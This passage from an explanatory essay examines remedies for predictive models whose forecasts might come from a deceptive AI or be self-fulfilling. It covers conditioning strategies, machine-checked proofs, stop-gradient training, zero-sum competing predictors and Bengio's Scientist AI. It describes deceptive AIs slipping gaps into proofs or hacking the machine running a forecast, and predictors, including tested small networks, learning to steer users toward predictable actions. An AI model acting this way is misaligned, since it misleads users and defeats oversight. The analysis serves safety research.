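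Such a delay would be useful in a simulation if it affected every developer. If progress ran at half speed everywhere, ten years would carry only the risk of five years at normal speed. If this slowdown had a natural probability of 50%, the ten-year risk would be about 14% with q at 0.001. That is almost as low as with the serious disaster, and the slowdown is much easier to ask for. However, it would not reduce the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts, because people would keep consulting the models they already had.

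### A shortage that AI caused

The world also had a severe chip shortage in 2026, but of memory chips, not the GPUs Jermyn had in mind. *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, identifies demand from AI data centers as the main cause. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that AI orders and multiyear contracts tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity.

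Buyers of other devices bear most of the loss. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and the average price of a phone to rise by almost 29%. It also expects new factories opening in 2028 to supply AI and servers first, because these earn memory makers higher margins.

So "there is a worldwide chip shortage" no longer clearly implies a world with less AI. A model trained on recent news might well treat it as evidence that AI is growing faster than factories can keep up, and assign the simulated years a higher h than if the user had set no condition. The user would have to describe a shortage that hits AI developers hardest, which is probably less likely, since suppliers have put AI developers first in this shortage.

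One shortage and one set of export controls suggest that moderately likely events slow AI less than people might have assumed in 2022. A model trained on this evidence will presumably reflect this in its predictions. But two cases can't show that no event would stop AI, and neither was as drastic as the loss of every chip factory.

### What a later disaster cannot undo

A shortage of new chips doesn't remove the models and machines that people already have. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models and run them on hardware of their own, which Mint's 2025 report *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes as a way around the chip bans. A government could forbid these models, but it couldn't easily find every copy. According to the report, limited access to chips made some Chinese services slow and led to usage limits, but people still used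 them. The simulated researchers could probably keep consulting a slow model as long as some of the old chips worked.

An event that ended all use would therefore have to be extreme. In an earlier example, a model trained today gave a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 to nobody using a generative model for five years. If that is right, an event with a 1% chance of happening would end all use in at most 1 in 1,000 of the cases where it happened. The user can ask for a fairly probable event after which people still use models, or for an event that ends all use but is so improbable that a deceptive AI is a better explanation for it.

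This matters less if only models much stronger than today's can make forecasts that people act on. A disaster could then prevent the dangerous forecasts while leaving ordinary chatbots in use. But writing a detailed forum page from ten years in the future takes a very strong model, and by the time one exists, other companies may have similar models.

The disaster also comes too late to lower q, so the risk can't fall below q. Text from 2026 describes capable AI systems in great detail, so a model trained on it presumably has a higher q than one trained in 2022, though nobody has measured either. In the ten-year comparison, the serious disaster stops helping once q exceeds about 1 in 300.

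Combining the disaster with an early training cutoff would avoid much of this. Suppose a model whose data ends in 2014 has a q of 1 in 1,000,000 and predicts that h will average 1% over the next thirty years. A forecast up to the end of 2044 then has a risk of about 26%. If a disaster with a natural probability of 1% strikes at the start of 2015 and cuts h to 0.05%, the risk is 1.5%. With a q of 0.01, the same disaster and the same h would give a risk of 51%. There would also be no strong predictive models in 2015 for the researchers to download. However, the user would have to accept a weaker model, and its training data would contain nothing about modern AI systems. If the model inferred that it had been built by 2026, that would also be good evidence against the disaster having stopped AI for long.

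## Remedies that leave AI in the simulated world

Jermyn's two remedies are meant to keep advanced AI out of the simulated world, while other proposals are designed for a world where it may be there. Some change what the user asks for, so that a deceptive AI is less likely to have written the answer or can do less harm if it did. Others change how developers train the predictor, so that it doesn't choose forecasts for their effects.

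### Many short forecasts

A user can limit each forecast to a few years ahead and request many of them. Jermyn would start by asking for the Alignment Forum five years from now, without any condition, and shorten the period if that seems too risky. Further forecasts could assume that researchers spend more of their time on the problems the user considers most important. This mild condition adds little risk. Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing the alignment problem into parts and using a separate forecast for each part.

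The earlier limit of about 1/p forecasts still applies, where p is each forecast's independent risk. Splitting a long forecast therefore helps only if the later years are more dangerous than the first. Suppose the risk of a deceptive AI arising is 0.2% in the coming year and averages 2% a year over the next fifty. If we ignore the chance that one already exists, a single fifty-year forecast has a risk of about 64%, while fifty separate forecasts of the coming year have a combined risk of about 10%.

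But fifty one-year forecasts are worth much less than fifty years of research, because they all start from what people know today. Jermyn expects the approach to work if alignment is a broad subject, with many problems that people can solve in parallel. If each result instead depends on the one before, short forecasts will never reach the later results.

Hubinger and colleagues also mention running several similar forecasts and taking the majority answer. If each has an independent 10% chance of coming from a deceptive AI, the chance that at least three out of five do is below 1%. This only works if a few bad forecasts do no harm by themselves, but a model might predict that the AI would try to hack the computer running the forecast. Voting also suits short answers better than essays, because honest researchers could write many different essays on the same subject, so there may be no majority.

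### Using one answer to get the next

To get a longer chain of research, a user might take the five years of work from one forecast, put it in the prompt as though it existed today, and ask for the next five years. Jermyn warns that this almost guarantees a powerful AI in the simulated world, because years of research appearing overnight would be hard to explain without one. If the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a natural explanation and q is 0.001, the risk of a deceptive AI is 99.9%.

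According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model would eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model wrote the research. That is still dangerous, because it might not expect that model to be aligned. It might also recognize the text as its own. Anything it wrote next would then be an accurate prediction of its own output, so requiring accuracy would no longer constrain its answer.

Using an answer to write a new question is much safer, as long as the research stays out of the prompt. In Jermyn's example, the user asks for a post from 2027 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". If the post recommends a neglected topic, the user can start again from the present and ask for five years in which the field works on it. If the model gives that a natural probability of 20%, the risk that a deceptive AI already exists is only 0.5%. The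 risk depends on how probable the new condition is, and it doesn't matter that the user got the idea from a forecast.

However, a deceptive AI may have written the first forecast, and it could recommend a topic where readers would struggle to spot its later deceptions. The user therefore has to count the risk of the whole series. If the risk is 2% a year, three five-year forecasts in a row carry a total risk of about 26%, the same as one fifteen-year forecast.

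A user could also ask how to use predictive models safely. Hubinger and colleagues think people are more likely to make progress on this than to solve alignment, so such progress would be weaker evidence of an AI author. For example, if q is 0.001, a condition with a natural probability of 5% carries a 2% risk of an AI author, compared with 91% for a condition with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000. But the simulated researchers might conclude that no safe method exists. By then, a careful developer might have used up its lead over competitors building the model.

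### Asking for no more than people could produce

Asking for better work than people usually produce makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend never asking for more than the model can deliver. A user could list conditions from most to least probable, measure how good the answers are at each step, and stop when they no longer improve. Suppose the answers are equally good whether the condition has a natural probability of 10% or 0.1%. With q at 0.001, choosing the less probable condition raises the risk of an AI author from 1% to 50% without improving the answers.

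Carefully chosen conditions can raise the limit on a model's output from what a typical person would write to what the best imaginable group of people could achieve. They can't safely raise it further, because a model asked for something no human society could produce would have to predict the output of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and expect that developers will need other methods for more capable systems.

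The limit has probably become stricter since the method was proposed. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, so training on that year's news would give a model good evidence that a proof of an open conjecture came from an AI, even if people could have found it. The method also relies on users to judge the answers. If a deceptive AI's false solution looks better than an honest partial one, the user will mistake it for an improvement and continue down the list.

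### Asking for a world with safer AI

The simulated world can contain AI without misleading anyone if that AI is honest. A user could describe a future in which all the leading companies build their systems by a method that seems safer than the usual ones. Hubinger and colleagues give the examples of whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed model of a human brain on a computer, and imitative amplification, in which developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of that model.

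Hubinger and colleagues argue that a forecast can help even people who already know a safe method and could use it themselves, because the simulated world can have advantages the real one lacks, such as better coordination between companies and more thorough testing. Suppose these conditions have a natural probability of 10% and cut the yearly risk of a deceptive AI from 3% to 1%. With q at 0.001, the risk of a ten-year forecast falls from 26% to about 10%, which is close to the result for the serious disaster in the earlier comparison. The simulated researchers would also still have capable models to experiment on.

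The user might go further and add news reports that a particular method has solved alignment, without explaining how. This helps only if the model already assigns the method some chance of working. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance, and that researchers would have a 50% chance of announcing success if the method worked and a 5% chance of announcing it by mistake if it didn't. After the announcement, the model should still assign the method only about a 9% chance of working. If it had assigned no chance at all, it could attribute the announcement only to a mistake or manipulation.

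Hubinger and colleagues don't think anyone knows enough about aligning powerful agents to rely on this remedy alone. They suggest that a user who tries to exclude AI from the simulated world could also specify that any AI built there would use the safer method, in case the exclusion fails. The remedy doesn't stop forecasts from being self-fulfilling, since people would have even more reason to consult an AI they could trust.

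### Accepting only machine-checkable proofs

A user could also accept only proofs that a computer can check, rather than try to control who writes the answer. Programs such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof, so a false theorem would have to get past the program as well as the reader. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work, because people knew how to formally verify almost none of what they would want from a powerful AI. They also thought any checking system would probably have weaknesses, especially if people then read the output.

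AI has since made such proofs much easier to obtain. Preparing a long proof for a computer to check used to take years. Thomas Hales and his colleagues needed more than a decade for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and finished in 2014. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 AI systems were also producing computer-checked proofs of research results. A user who insists on checked proofs therefore gives up far less mathematics than they would have in 2023.

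But these AI systems worked on the problems directly. A user who can get a theorem proved that way has little reason to look for the proof in a forecast of the 2050 forum.

A proof checker also can't ensure that a theorem is the one the user needs. Suppose the forum page contains a checked proof that every model trained by a certain method is safe. The proof relies on a formal definition of "safe" and on assumptions about the training. A deceptive AI could leave a gap in the definition, or prove a theorem whose assumptions no real system satisfies. Users can reduce this danger by writing the statement themselves and running the proof through the checker without reading it, but they first have to know which statement would be enough. Much of what they want from the forum, such as interpretations of experiments and advice on what to study next, has no formal statement.

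### Training a predictor to disregard its influence

The proposals that change the predictor are mainly meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. By themselves they don't lower q or h, so an honest forecast could still reproduce a deceptive AI's work.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing one. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one prediction is correct and it has no self-fulfilling prophecies to choose between. The counterfactual oracle design is meant to achieve this by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads.

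The property is hard to define completely. A definition has to cover people's reactions to a forecast and correlations with similar models, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a forecast can also change which questions people ask next. A predictor that followed causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, would ignore the correlations. To ignore people's reactions too, it would have to follow "lonely" causal decision theory, which also leaves out the choice's effects on other agents. But controlling which decision theory a model learns seems extremely difficult.

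Developers have more control over the training signal. If they train a model on events that its own forecasts influenced, they can block the part of the signal that passes through that influence. Training then moves the forecast toward what happened but doesn't reward it for changing what happened. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyze this method. With quadratic loss, each training step changes the forecast p to

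p + η · (f(p) − p)

on average, where f(p) is the event's true probability given the forecast and η is a small step size. The forecast stops moving only when p = f(p), which is a fixed point.

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasting a 100% chance of a run scored best, and the fixed points were 10%, 60% and 90%. With the signal blocked, a model that starts at 59% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% moves up to 90%. Either forecast becomes accurate, and the model gets no reward for making the bank's future more certain. But whether the bank survives may depend on a two-point difference in the model's first guess.

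### Ordering the models

When models learn from text that similar models wrote, each model's training target depends on the others' behavior, and more than one outcome may be consistent. Treutlein suggests ordering the models to prevent this. The first model learns only from human writing, and each later model may also learn from the output of earlier ones, but never from its own output or that of later models. Each model's training target is then determined before its training starts. The ordering also removes the starting point for correlated reasoning, because the first model has no similar models in its data to coordinate with.

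This fixes what the models learn, but people will still react to their forecasts. In the traffic example, the first model would predict an 80% chance of a jam because nobody in its data reads forecasts. The second would predict 20%, having learned that drivers read the first model's forecast and stay home. Each forecast is right only if drivers don't read it.

The order is also hard to maintain. Developers would have to know which model wrote each text, and the first model would need the same clean human data that the proposal to remove AI text requires. Reinforcement learning breaks the order too, because it trains a model on its own output.

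### Making predictors compete

Hudson lets predictors consider their influence but arranges the scores so that they can't gain from it. A user who is choosing between several actions asks two predictors, A and B, what would happen after each one. Once the user has acted, predictor A receives

S_A = s(p_A, o) − s(p_B, o)

where o is what happened, p_A and p_B are the two forecasts for the chosen action, and s is a strictly proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic one. Predictor B receives the same amount with the opposite sign, so the scores add up to zero. If there are more than two predictors, each has the average of the others' scores subtracted from its own.

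When both predictors know the true probabilities and report them, steering the user toward a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels out. A predictor can outscore its competitor only by being more accurate.

Hudson's main result also depends on the user believing the more favorable forecast for each action and then taking the action that looks best. In the earlier example, one plan had a 50% chance of success and another had 25%, and a single predictor could improve its score by reporting 20% for the better plan. With two predictors, suppose one reports 20% and the other is honest. The user believes the 50% forecast and takes the better plan, which tests the false forecast, and the dishonest predictor can expect a score of about −0.22. If both report 20%, the user takes the worse plan and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.22 by reporting 50% instead.

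Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the user always takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and all forecasts for that action are honest. The predictors gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but their forecasts for those don't have to be exactly right. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this result, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

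A user can search a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about twenty comparisons for a million actions. Each action has to be described in detail, because a forecast can influence how the user carries out a vague one. In an example from Hudson, a professor asks about restaurants without saying what they would order, so a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could still lead them to choose something cheap.

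Hudson tested the method on the small networks that advised a simulated user. Without it, they had learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. With zero-sum scores, they became more accurate about all eight actions, and the user's results kept improving. One version had a network compete against an exact copy of itself. Another randomly switched off parts of a single network to get two different forecasts from it. In networks that had already learned to manipulate, competition between differing forecasts removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than training that only stopped rewarding it.

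The proofs assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities. If one is better informed, it can gain a larger lead by steering the user toward the option for which its competitor's estimates are least accurate. Suppose two plans have a 60% and a 55% chance of success. Predictor A has these figures, but B estimates 55% and 20%. If A reports honestly, the user takes the better plan and A leads by 0.005. If A reports 50% and 56% instead, the user takes the worse plan and A leads by about 0.30. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but if each expected the other to give the same answer as itself, every answer would seem to score zero, and neither would have an incentive to report honestly.

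The method also needs someone to choose the action, and nobody chooses for all the readers of a published forecast. A newspaper could instead treat publication as the action. It would ask the model how likely a crash would be if the paper printed a forecast of 30%, and how likely if it printed 95%, then decide which to print.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would handle such forecasts in a similar way. Its main part is a predictor without goals, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. They acknowledge that even a pure predictor might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe how to remove that choice.

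The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward it, adjust it or select one version over another because of the effects of its forecasts. If they later observe those effects, they can add them to a new model's training data as ordinary observations.

The predictor does learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it treats a published answer as something imposed from outside. Bengio and colleagues write this with the "do" notation from the theory of causation, which marks a value that somebody sets by intervening. For a crash forecast, a separate program called the scaffold looks for a number q such that

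q = Q(crash | do(the published forecast is q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the stock market example, it would find 30% and 95%. The scaffold then chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, and a criterion that favored safety would select 30%. The traffic example has no fixed point, so the scaffold could publish the number with the smallest error, which is 50% and misses by 30 points. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of serious harm too much.

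This moves the choice between futures from the predictor to people, who then have to choose well. Hubinger and colleagues had noted that anyone who could specify desirable outcomes, and who rewarded predictions for bringing them about, would effectively be building an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even though the predictor isn't. The search is also practical only for short answers, because a scaffold can try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 but not every possible forum page.

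Scientist AI might also help with deceptive authors. Its training data records most text as a claim somebody made, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A user could then ask whether a proposal would work, instead of asking what a forum post from 2050 would say. If the predictor answered honestly, the user would no longer depend on what a deceptive AI might write. But the predictor has to learn what "true" means for claims nobody has checked, and Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that experiments still need to test. They also concede that a model might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which this method would miss.

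Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They define R by grouping possible predictors by how well each fits the training target, then taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favors any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect both to be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't reward that. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. A proof checker could confirm the inequality but couldn't show that C and R are small.

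The design is still a list of requirements and lacks a finished method for turning ordinary text into labelled claims. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and other controls. In its example, an AI agent proposes a software patch, and the system compares the patch's predicted consequences with safety limits before allowing it.

The theorem also covers only one predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several predictors would remain safe together, and people in 2050 would probably consult many.
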